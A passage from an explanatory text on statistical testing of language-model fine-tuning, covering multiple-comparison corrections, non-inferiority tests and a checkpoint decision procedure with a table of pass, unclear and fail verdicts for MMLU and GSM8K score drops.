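If each of eight independent tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an undamaged model triggers at least one about a third of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here lowers it from 0.05 to about 0.006. DPO's drop in GSM8K score with 2,000 patterns remains significant after this correction (p ≈ 0.002), but its drop with 4,000 patterns does not (p ≈ 0.04).

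Kübler and colleagues also combine the results by adding up the flips from all the tests, which is best at detecting a small loss everywhere, or by taking only the largest standardised fall, which suits damage to a single ability. Adding up the flips would protect refusals poorly, because thousands of MMLU questions would outweigh a few hundred refusal prompts. The Python library *evalci* (2026) handles paired answers, related questions and corrections for many benchmarks.

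Corrections reduce false alarms but make real damage harder to confirm. A developer who releases a model only if it passes every non-inferiority test doesn't need a correction. A model with an unacceptable loss on any test has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, so its chance of passing them all is also at most 5%.

An undamaged model may often fail under this rule, however. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of eight independent tests, it has only a 17% chance of passing them all. Raising that to 80% requires a 97% chance on each test, which takes about twice as many questions.

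### A decision procedure

Before training, the developer writes down a suppression target and a tolerance for each test. For the gemma-3-12b story model, these might be 85% suppression, a one-point fall on MMLU and a two-point fall on GSM8K, which has too few questions for a stricter limit. Rare failures such as loops need their own limit. If 100 long stories contain no loops, the true rate could still be 3%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 stories without a loop.

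The developer also saves most of the questions for a final test. Picking the highest-scoring checkpoint favours checkpoints that got lucky, so the scores used to pick it can't also serve as the final test.

During training, the developer saves a checkpoint each time preference accuracy rises by 10 points. At each checkpoint, they measure suppression, drift, loops and the model's score on a sample of about 2,000 MMLU questions. They also use these results to plot the trade-off curve. For each score, they calculate the range within 1.645 standard errors of the measured fall and use it to reach one of three verdicts. The table shows the verdicts for the published figures, using a tolerance of one point.

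| Model and test | Fall (points) | Range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTPO, 8,000 patterns, MMLU | −0.2 | −1.2 to 0.8 | Pass: the whole range is below 1 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns, GSM8K | 1.2 | −0.9 to 3.3 | Unclear: the range includes 1 |
| FTPO, 2,000 patterns, MMLU | 3.1 | 2.1 to 4.1 | Fail: the whole range is above 1 |

If a result is unclear during training, the developer continues training and uses more questions at the next checkpoint. If the model clearly fails any test at two checkpoints in a row, the developer stops training and returns to the last checkpoint before the first fail. Requiring two fails in a row reduces the false alarms that come from checking often. With 2,000 MMLU questions and a flip rate of 14%, a clear fail requires a measured drop of about 2.4 points. The developer also stops training once the model reaches the suppression target, because going further adds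 risk for little benefit.

The chosen checkpoint then goes through the full set of tests once, on the questions set aside. About 12,000 MMLU questions would remain, enough to give an undamaged model a 90% chance of passing when the allowed loss is one percentage point. An inconclusive result counts as a fail until tests on more questions resolve it.

If the model fails, the developer can scale down the adapter or return to an earlier checkpoint, then test again on new questions. If no version meets both the suppression target and the tolerances, using the original model with the backtracking sampler is better than loosening the tolerances.
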